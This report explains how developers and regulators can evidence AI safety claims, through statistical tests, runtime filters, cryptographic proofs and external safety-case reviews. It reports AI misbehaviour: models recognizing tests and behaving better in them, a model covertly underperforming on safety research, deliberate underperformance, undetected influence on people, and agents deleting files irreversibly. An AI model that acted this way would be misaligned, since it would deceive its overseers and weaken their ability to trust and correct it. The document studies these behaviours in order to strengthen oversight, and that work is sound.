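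With such a tight tolerance, waiting for scans becomes a bigger problem than labelling them. Suppose the versions disagree on 10 scans a day, two of them urgent, and the new version is no worse. The developer then needs about 155,000 scans for an 80% chance of passing. Specialists would label only the 770 or so on which the versions disagree, but the hospital would take 77 days to produce all the scans, longer than the 30 days needed for a test from scratch. The developer would do better to run both versions on 11 weeks of archived scans that neither was trained on.

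An average can also hide a failure on one kind of scan. If the new version's error rate rose by 10 percentage points on the new scanners, which produce 2% of scans at release, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.2 points. DISCERN can give a separate verdict for each kind of scan, dividing the permitted error among them. In a trial with eight categories, it located 89% of the harmful changes that Balachandran introduced in single categories. For the scan reader, each category would also need its own tolerance.

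### Many updates in a row

Suppose the developer releases an update every week, and all 52 in a year are harmful. If each independent test has a 5% chance of approving a harmful update, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Most updates are not harmful, of course. But even if only five of them are, the chance is 23%.

A tool can also deteriorate even when every test result is correct. Suppose the scan reader starts at 0.0005 misses per scan and each update adds 0.00015. Every update is within the tolerance of 0.0002, but the fourth takes the tool over its limit. After 52 updates it would miss about 17 findings a day instead of one. Feng and colleagues (2021) call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the one before.

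The developer can limit wrong approvals by setting a single error budget for all updates. It fixes the total chance of ever making a wrong approval at, say, 5%, and divides that among the tests. With 52 equal shares, each test may have at most about a 0.1% chance of a wrong approval, and a test without failures needs 2.3 times as many scans as it would at 5%. If the developer doesn't know how many updates will follow, it can give the *k*th update a share proportional to 1/*k*². The first test then gets 3% and the second 0.76%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many updates follow. By the 52nd update, a test without failures needs almost four times as many scans as it would at 5%. Feng and colleagues also proposed a scheme that adds to the budget after good outcomes, which can make later tests less demanding.

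Balachandran says that the shrinking shares rule out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense", but this holds only for updates that exceed their tolerance. An update that adds 0.00015 misses per scan is correctly approved at a tolerance of 0.0002, and no error budget prevents the added misses from accumulating over 52 such updates.

Comparing every version with a fixed reference model prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates. If each new version must add fewer than 0.0002 misses per scan to the rate of version 2.3, the total loss since version 2.3 stays below 0.0002 after any number of updates. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to test against both the original device and the latest version. Testing against the latest version is useful because, if version 2.7 is much better than version 2.3, an update could lose the whole improvement and still match the original.

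A fixed reference becomes less useful with age. Later versions tend to disagree with it more often, so each comparison needs more labels. The reference may also perform badly on new equipment, and then matching it proves little. The developer should keep testing against the absolute limit of 1 miss in 1,000, which does not depend on any earlier version.

Frequent releases make that harder. With weekly updates, specialists check only 700 scans of each version. Even if they find no misses, the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 230, more than four times the limit. The developer can't support its central claim for any version unless the comparison with an earlier version is strong enough to supply the missing evidence. Updating the tool four times a year would give each version about 9,000 checks.

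### Systems that learn while people use them

Some systems have no separate versions to compare. Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues (2022), in *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered*, distinguish locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from continuous learning algorithms, which change in real time as new data arrive. A scan reader that learned from every scan might adapt well to the hospital's own patients, but it could also reinforce biases in their care without anyone noticing.

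The source of the corrections also matters. If the tool treats a scan as normal whenever no doctor reports a problem, it learns to overlook findings similar to those that both it and the doctors have missed. The specialists' random checks would be a safer source, but scans that the tool has learned from are no longer independent evidence of its performance.

American radiologists' organizations questioned in 2020 whether the FDA could ensure that such systems were safe without a doctor overseeing each use. The FDA does not exclude them in its guidance. It will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software may change itself. A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals if it states which local conditions justify them.

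Local learning multiplies the evidence a developer needs. If 200 hospitals each use an AI scan reader that adapts to that hospital's patients, the developer has 200 models to check, and a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about the other 199. Pooling the results could hide a hospital where the tool has become dangerous.

A cautious developer can let one copy of the model learn in the background while a locked copy reads the scans. Every few months the developer freezes the learning copy, compares it with the locked one and with a fixed reference, and releases it if it passes. The tool adapts more slowly, but every answer comes from a tested version. If the system must change with every scan, the developer would have to prove that no permitted change can invalidate the claim, and nobody knows how to do that for a tool that reads scans.

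### Certificates that survive a change of model

A developer can try to certify what an AI agent is able to do with its software tools, such as commands to move or delete files, instead of certifying the model that controls the agent. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) proposes a method that places a filter between the model and its tools, and limits the probability that any model behind the filter causes a specified irreversible harm during a task.

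Suppose the invented hospital also uses an agent to organize its archive of scans, and the harm is the permanent loss of an original scan. Engineers reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write and whether it is in a protected folder. Each combination of facts is a state. They also list the types of action the agent can take, including HALT, which hands control to a person. They then use logs of earlier tasks to estimate how often each action in each state leads to each next state, with a margin for error.

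The method then works backwards from the end of the task. Vₖ(s) is an upper bound on the chance of harm within the next k steps from state s. It is 1 if the harm has already happened, 0 after HALT, and otherwise

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a and plausible probabilities q of Σ q(s′) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The calculation assumes that the model always picks the most dangerous permitted action, and that the true probabilities are the worst that are plausible given the logs. If the resulting bound on risk is too high, the method forbids actions one at a time until the bound is acceptable, selecting those that add a lot of risk and that the task seldom needs. Since the bound covers the worst possible model, a company can replace the model without recalculating the bound.

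The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- The yes-or-no facts and the chosen action are enough to predict what happens next. Nothing else in the agent's history matters.
- Harm is permanent, so an agent cannot cause it and then undo it before the end of the task.
- HALT is always available and always safe.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model takes it.

Engineers must also list every possible result of each action, because the guarantee fails if any are missing. Baheri and Wei calculate what happens if the first assumption is slightly wrong. If the agent's history can shift the probabilities of the next state by a total of η, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over a task of T steps. With η = 0.01 and 20 steps, the increase could be up to 10 percentage points, which is far too much for a serious harm.

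The last assumption is the most likely to fail when the model changes. Deleting a file has the same effect whichever model gives the command, but if the filter treats "run a script" as one type of action, a more capable model may write scripts that do things no script in the logs did. The action "send an email asking for permission" may also succeed more often when a more persuasive model writes the email. Engineers can divide actions into finer categories, but they have to think of the relevant differences before the new model arrives.

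The method also needs a lot of data for rare harms. Suppose the logs show 10,000 uses of a command that could overwrite a scan but never did, and there are 50 combinations of state and action to estimate. At 95% confidence, the method still has to allow for a 2% chance of harm per use, or about a one in three chance over 20 uses. Reducing the allowance to 0.1% per use would take 3.8 million logged uses. The method's bound needs this much data for the same reason as Hoeffding's inequality, and a bound designed for rare failures would reach 0.1% with only about 6,900 uses without harm. In practice, the filter would probably forbid the command.

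In tests with seven agents, six of them built on openly available language models, the filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 tasks. This is consistent with a true rate of unsafe outcomes of up to about 0.3%. In a simulated file system, the filter also remained safe against a hazard that did not appear in the logs. A simpler method, which treated the logged frequencies as the true ones, certified the same system as safe and then failed. Developers should report how many tasks the agent completed alongside such figures, because a filter that permits only HALT would get a perfect certificate without letting the agent complete any tasks.

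The certificate covers only harms that the filter can detect from its list of facts. The filter could stop the archive agent from deleting a scan, but no filter can detect that the scan reader has missed a finding, so a new version of the scan reader would still need a comparison or a full test.

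## Letting outsiders check that the evidence is real

The developer being assessed usually keeps the records behind its dossier. An outsider who reads "1 miss in 6,000 checks" has to ask whether the test ran as described, whether it ran on the system now in use, and whether the developer left out worse results. Cryptography and special hardware can do a lot to protect against a faked test or a swapped model, but much less against the omission of a result that nobody recorded.

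### Tying a result to one version

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used one, the word "hello" has a 64-character fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba, while the fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the evidence entry for the invented scan reader contains the fingerprint of version 2.3, the hospital can calculate the fingerprint of its own copy and compare the two. If they match, the entry refers to exactly the file the hospital is running.

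The developer should also fingerprint the test data, the scoring program and the results. Zhao's machine-readable entry has a fingerprint only for the model and an ordinary link to the test log, so a developer could rewrite the log without changing the entry. A fingerprint also doesn't show that anyone ran the test, because a developer can write an invented result next to a genuine fingerprint.

### Running the test inside trusted hardware

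A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a safety test for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other:

1. The enclave starts, and its chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running.
2. The developer and the auditor check that statement. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test questions and the scoring program. Neither sees what the other sent.
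3. The enclave runs the test and calculates one overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program to that result. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics card, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also had to be compressed. The compressed version got 51.4% of the questions right on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics card, though other settings differed too. An enclave can certify that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a developer that tests the compressed model and sells the full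 one still needs to compare them.

Newer graphics cards have removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a model with 229 billion parameters with and without this protection. The protection reduced speed by about 1.5% on four cards and 3% on eight, although the loss was 30% to 40% when the software was badly configured. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also gives low figures for an earlier generation of cards, with a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

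Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and took the security for granted. Outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. But a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the test questions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this hardware could be used to prove that a given safety evaluation produced a given result, but regulators would need further research before they could rely on such proof.

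An enclave will sign results even if they were calculated from bad data. If the developer supplies 6,000 easy scans and calls them random, the signature will be genuine even though the failure probability is wrong. The hospital should therefore choose the scans, and the specialists should sign their own answers.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, such as an AI model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model on every test input, and produces a proof that each output came from weights with that fingerprint. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score without trusting the developer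 or a chip.

Their system works with many kinds of model, but only tiny ones. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds to produce and 2.7 seconds to check. At that speed, proving the 2,995 results that the scan reader's limit requires would take one machine 96 days. Another system from 2024, zkLLM, was built specifically for language models. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, it could prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

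Progress since then has been fast. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype that they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens a second on one graphics card, and anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds without a graphics card. Generating the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-card time as running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, a task FlashProve could do in about nine seconds.

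FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves longer exchanges with smaller models. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times the computing time of the answer itself, and costs 6.4 cents. Proving an evaluation with 2,995 exchanges of that length would therefore cost about $190 and take one graphics card a little over three days, which is practical for a safety test. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Six or seven such evaluations would be enough to expose a secret model, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

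Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because the usual decimal arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the most likely next token differed between the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model at about 14% of positions. The versions are close enough for many purposes, but a developer who tests the usual version and serves the whole-number one cannot claim that the test evidence applies to the model it serves.

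A faster method uses spot checks. The provider commits to a fingerprint of every intermediate value in the model's calculation, and the customer then asks to see a few of those values, chosen at random. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to make the commitment, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. The guarantee is weaker because it depends on a substituted model producing noticeably different intermediate values.

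### Checking which model is in use

The hospital can take a fingerprint of the scan reader's file because the file is on its own computers. A company that uses a chatbot over the internet never sees the chatbot's file, and the provider could send some of the company's requests to a cheaper model that nobody has tested.

Schnabl and colleagues propose running the chatbot inside an enclave, which first checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the public log. Each answer would then come with a signed statement identifying the model and its test score. Few customers can get this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the interfaces of four major vendors and found that none offered it.

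South and colleagues suggest instead that the provider answer at once and let customers later challenge any answer by demanding a proof that the tested model would have given it. If the tested model would not have given 5% of the answers, 59 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The provider must not know in advance which answers the customer will challenge. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the provider must also fix the source of randomness before answering, or it may be unable to reproduce an honest answer.

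Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a FlashProve proof applies only to the tokens selected for checking, which in the main benchmark was one per request. A customer also needs to get the tested model's fingerprint from someone other than the provider, such as a regulator or an auditor, who could supply it from the dossier. A failed exact check is not in itself evidence of fraud, because none of 192 stored replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token.

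### Keeping bad results in the record

A developer with a genuine model and genuine tests can still delete the results it dislikes. A chained log makes this visible by calculating each entry's fingerprint partly from the one before. A toy rule shows how. Start with 50, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the day's misses, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

| Day | Misses | Calculation | Fingerprint | If someone later changes Tuesday to 0 |
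|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 7 × 50 + 0 = 350 | 59 | 59 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 7 × 59 + 2 = 415 | 27 | 25 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 7 × 27 + 0 = 189 | 92 | 78 |

If the hospital wrote down 92 on Wednesday evening, it will notice that the altered log ends in 78. Deleting Tuesday's entry would give 25. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since reporting 14 misses on Wednesday would bring the altered log back to 92. With a real hash function, nobody knows how to find such a correction. But somebody outside the company must hold the latest fingerprint, or the developer can change Tuesday's entry and recalculate everything after it.

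A tree-shaped log, or Merkle tree, combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains at the top. In a log of 6,000 checks, an auditor can confirm that one check is included by using its entry and 13 other fingerprints, without seeing the other 5,999 results. The developer can also prove that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's.

Neither kind of log can reveal a test that the developer never entered. Suppose the scan reader is exactly at its failure limit, and so has a 5% chance of passing a test on 2,995 archived scans. If the developer secretly runs 20 such tests on different scans, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can then log only a passing test, and every fingerprint and signature will be valid. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent this, because the developer has its own copy of the model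 and can run the tests elsewhere first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information about the most capable models rarely allows outsiders to tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

The usual remedy is to register each test in advance with an outsider, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The developer files a plan that gives the model's fingerprint, the source of the scans, how many specialists will check, what counts as a miss and the pass mark. The plan also sets a date by which the developer must report the result, even if the model fails or the test is abandoned. A developer who filed twenty plans and reported one result would look suspicious. An assessor who can see all the attempts can also adjust for their number, for example by dividing the permitted 5% error among them.

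Registration alone does not stop a developer from secretly trying out a test first and registering it only if the model passes. The test therefore has to use data that the developer cannot have when it files the plan. This is easy for the scan reader, because a plan filed on 28 February can cover scans that the hospital will take in March and April. For a chatbot, an auditor could write new questions after registration and keep them secret inside an enclave, though the developer can still prepare for the type of question it expects.

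### When a model recognizes a test

An authentic result may still not represent how a system behaves in use. Some AI models can distinguish a staged scenario from a real request and may behave better in the staged one. The clues might be that the situation is too tidy or that the company in it does not exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models misbehaved less, but their outputs more often included statements that the model was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the test, and the pass rate alone cannot show how much.

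A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests, always behaves well in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. Then

failure probability in use = failure probability in tests / (1 − r)

If 2,995 tests without a failure would support a limit of 1 in 1,000, they support only 1 in 500 when the model recognized half of them as tests, 1 in 100 when it recognized 90%, and no limit when it recognized all of them. The recognized share, r, is hard to estimate. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives a rough figure at best, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it or mention one without changing its behaviour.

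Evidence from real use should therefore count for more. The hypothetical hospital could wait until the tool has read all 2,000 of the day's scans before choosing the 100 that specialists will check, so that nothing about a scan could reveal that it will be checked. A chatbot's developer can do the same with a random sample of finished conversations, if privacy rules allow it. If tests show no problems but a sample like this does, the developer should withdraw the claim.

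For catastrophic risks, and for any model before release, tests may be nearly the only evidence. A developer can make tests harder to recognize by replaying real requests, and can release the model to a few users first. If the model may have recognized a test, the developer should discount a pass more than a failure. A failure can also mislead, because a model might take a risk in an obvious simulation that it would avoid if it thought the harm was real.

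### Evidence that AI systems help to produce

Developers can also use AI to write test questions, grade answers and search for failures. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An enclave would still sign such work, because the software ran exactly as described.

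A failure found by an AI system is still useful because a person can usually confirm it, but a report that the system found nothing is much weaker evidence. The developer can estimate how much the system misses by planting known failures. If it finds 30 of 50 planted failures and 6 real ones, it has probably missed about 4 more real ones, assuming they are as easy to find as the planted ones. This assumption fails if the system recognizes planted failures and searches harder for them, so people should also recheck a random sample of its ordinary work. The dossier should record which model did which part, so that a later discovery about a model reopens every entry that depends on it.

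### What to disclose, and to whom

Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential. If a developer publishes its test questions, the next model may learn the answers in training, and a description of a successful attack helps the next attacker. Patients also have a claim to privacy. A company has much less justification for hiding its failure rate or its definition of a failure, because buyers cannot judge the product without them. The definition was the main problem in the Epic sepsis case.

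Cryptography eases some of these conflicts but does not remove them. South and colleagues describe a choice between publishing every test output and publishing only a total, with a proof that it is correct. Rivals could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. Publishing only the total prevents this, but outsiders then cannot see whether a good average hides poor results for one group. If the scan reader's single miss came from the 120 or so checks on the new scanners, the figure "1 in 6,000" would not show that. The developer could prove a separate total for each kind of scan, but this would reveal problems only in the groups that somebody thought to ask about.

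Fingerprints can also leak private data when an entry has few possible values. A six-digit scan number followed by "miss" or "no miss" allows only two million combinations, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. The developer should add a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. If the hospital has to delete a patient's scan, it can leave the fingerprint in the log. Outsiders can then still check that the log is intact, but nobody will be able to read that scan again.

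Brundage and colleagues suggest summarized or redacted reports for the public and full ones for the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. A few auditors could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. For the scan reader, the tiers might look like this, with each group also seeing everything in the rows above:

| Who | What they can see |
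|---|---|
| The public | Claims, limits, the definition of a miss, results with their uncertainty, and the number of registered tests with and without results |
| Hospitals that use the tool | Results by scanner and patient group, open defeaters and the fingerprint of the tested version |
| The regulator or notified body | The full argument, the records of each test, and every redaction with the reason for it |
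| Named inspectors, on site | The model's weights, identifiable scans and unused test questions |

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive to share directly. That would protect the secrets, but auditors would depend on an AI system's account of evidence they cannot read. An inspector with access to the originals should at least check a random sample of the summaries against them.

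## How a regulator can assess a dossier

Genuine evidence can still fail to support a claim. A regulator therefore has to judge whether the developer's tests, proofs and records justify its claims, and then decide what the developer may do with the system.

The cheap checks should come first, because a missing definition is reason enough to send a dossier back before anyone spends weeks on statistics. For the invented scan reader, an assessment in seven steps might go like this:

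| Step | What the regulator does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and definitions | Checks what the claim covers, for which version and until when | Version, patients and expiry date are clear, but there is no list of the conditions that count as urgent |
| 2. Ways to cause harm | Makes its own list before reading the developer's | Doctors may read unflagged scans less carefully, or a flag may land on the wrong patient's record; no claim covers either |
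| 3. Argument | Looks for ways a claim could be false even though its evidence is true | The tool and the specialists may overlook the same findings (defeater D-3) |
| 4. Key numbers | Recalculates them from the source data | The overall bound is correct, but the new scanners have too few checks |
| 5. Re-test | Tests the tool on scans the developer has never seen | No miss on 59 urgent scans from the archive |
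| 6. Monitoring | Sets off an alarm on purpose and watches what people do | The alarm works, but nobody answers it at weekends |
| 7. Decision | Accepts, restricts or rejects | Restricts |

For step 4, the regulator starts from 1 miss in 6,000 checks. The 95% upper bound is the failure probability p at which one miss or none would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^6000 + 6,000 × p × (1 − p)^5999 = 0.05

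This gives p = 0.00079, as the developer reported. But the developer set a separate limit of 1 in 100 for the new scanners, which supplied only about 120 of the checks. Even with no misses among those 120, the upper bound is 2.5%, well over that limit. To show that the new scanners meet it, the specialists would need 299 checks without a miss, which would take eight days if they read all 40 of the new scanners' daily scans.

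The re-test in step 5 can be small because the regulator picks only urgent scans, at random from patients whose diagnoses the hospital later confirmed. As before, 59 urgent scans without a miss are enough to support the limit. The later diagnoses also largely resolve D-3, except for patients who never received one.

The regulator should accept a claim if no remaining doubt could change the decision, restrict the system if the evidence supports only a narrower claim, and reject the dossier if the evidence doesn't support any useful version of the claim. In this case, it could allow the tool on the older scanners for 12 months, once somebody is on duty to answer weekend alarms. Doctors would sort scans from the new scanners by hand until the 299 checks are complete. The developer would also have three months to define "urgent" and study how carefully doctors read unflagged scans.

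### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Most of these steps are harder when nobody can count failures. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes one such assessment. Six reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

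DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that the model it tested did not have both.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that requires resolving every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their concerns. Then they checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, worked out how the system could cause harm, and searched for counter-examples. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails.

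DeepMind's safety case left basic terms undefined. It did not say what counts as severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose a threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable condition under which it would stop being valid. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

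Two incidents are counter-examples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Ordinary controls failed to prevent the harm in both cases, even though nobody used stealth.

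Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold, but CrowdStrike's is above it, and one clear exception refutes the premise that this cannot happen. The two events show that a single approved change can do enormous damage. But both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could deliberately get such a change approved.

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. Their counter-cases add three objections:

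- DeepMind had no proof that the model was not deliberately underperforming on the tests.
- Human oversight may not keep up with AI systems that work faster and produce more than people can review. In DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.
- Tests of a model reveal little about whether the company controls changes properly, trains its safety staff or resists commercial pressure.

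The reviewers spotted many of the problems in their first, unstructured reading, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more. At the end, they found that they had never followed up some of these early doubts, such as that the case addressed whether the model could scheme but not how likely it was to try. A regulator should therefore keep the first list of concerns and return to it before deciding. The least productive step was a formal rating of how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The two people who did this found it valuable, but the results were not directly useful.

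With closer contact, the reviewers say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before continuing. They recommend that developers supply:

- the decision that the case supports, and the exact version, users and setting it covers;
- the argument in a structured form, with its assumptions, open defeaters and weakest parts;
- a log of hazards, the acceptable risk for each one and an estimate of the risk that remains;
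- the full design of each test, with the reasons for the pass mark and any measures against deliberate underperformance;
- the period for which the case holds, and the evidence or changes that would end it;
- access to run tests independently or, failing that, sample logs, monitoring results and examples of failures.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in a published case. It is weaker evidence of how well they would judge a real application, because the reviewers held what may have been a research paper to the standard of a release decision. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a sensible way to counter a developer's bias, but a regulator must be able to recognize a good case too.

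### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has had much more access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of its risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided the unredacted text, along with a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

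METR rated each major claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It classed a problem as critical only if it was severe enough to change the report's conclusion. Regulators could use the same scheme to judge whether a conclusion is correct separately from whether the argument for it is good.

METR found no critical problems and agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible". However, it was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognize that it was being tested. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level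 researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them.

The same survey was central to a section on automated research in another Anthropic report, which METR reviewed that spring. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a mistake METR could detect only because Anthropic shared details of the follow-up. The review adds that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have distinguished a 1% risk from a 49% risk.

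METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator deciding before release would not have those months of use, so it should probably ask for more evidence if it received the same report.

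The reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. METR dropped two significant and six minor objections after Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report. But a confidentiality agreement let Anthropic veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details. Until then, readers can't tell from mild published reviews whether a harsh one was withheld. However, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was conducting each review, so readers could have noticed if one never appeared.

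A company can also simply not ask for a review. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust overseeing Anthropic had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

In all these reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR itself assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That is closer to what a regulator needs, because an assessor who only comments on the developer's argument may miss a danger that the developer left out.

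### Too few reviewers, and whether language models can help

Careful review takes a lot of skilled labour. If each of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had taken four person-months to review, the work would have occupied about 88 people full-time for three years. A device with a narrow claim should take less time than a general-purpose model, but a living dossier needs further reviews as it changes. The work also requires people who understand safety engineering, machine learning and testing. DeepMind's reviewers, some of whom were working on their first safety case, suggest that new teams practise on a small case that others have already assessed.

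Language models could take over some of the reading. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that safety arguments can fill several hundred pages and that people still review most of them by hand. Its researchers turned rules for good arguments into prompts, had language models review arguments, and concluded that the models could not yet replace human reviewers. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that tools that use language models to find defeaters are promising but have limited coverage and depend on human judgment. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines how to check the doubts that a model raises.

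The 2025 findings are about older models, and current ones are far more capable. A regulator should test the model it plans to use, for example by planting errors in dossiers that experts have already checked. This test reveals little about how the model handles mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

Automated reviews can also skip some of the material they are meant to cover. Anthropic used a language model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic then had people do a basic check of those environments. METR recommends using several different models for such work, ideally with people verifying their judgments. A second model adds little, though, if it misses the same errors as the first.

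For now, language models seem best suited to checking that every claim has evidence, that versions and dates match, and that the arithmetic is correct. People should decide whether the list of dangers is complete and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator should not rely only on a model made by the company it is assessing.

### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

Automation can also keep an assessment up to date. ETSI, one of three standards organizations that the EU officially recognizes, published a specification for this, TS 104 008, in January 2026. Its method is called "continuous auditing based conformity assessment". In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems.

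Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains how the method works:

1. The developer collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and internal policies.
2. It translates them into qualities such as accuracy or privacy, identifies the risks to each one, and chooses metrics and thresholds that software can read.
3. Software gathers logs, test results and data samples, and compares them with the thresholds.
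4. The software updates the system's conformity status and links each finding to a requirement and its evidence. After a repair, the next cycle checks whether the repair worked.

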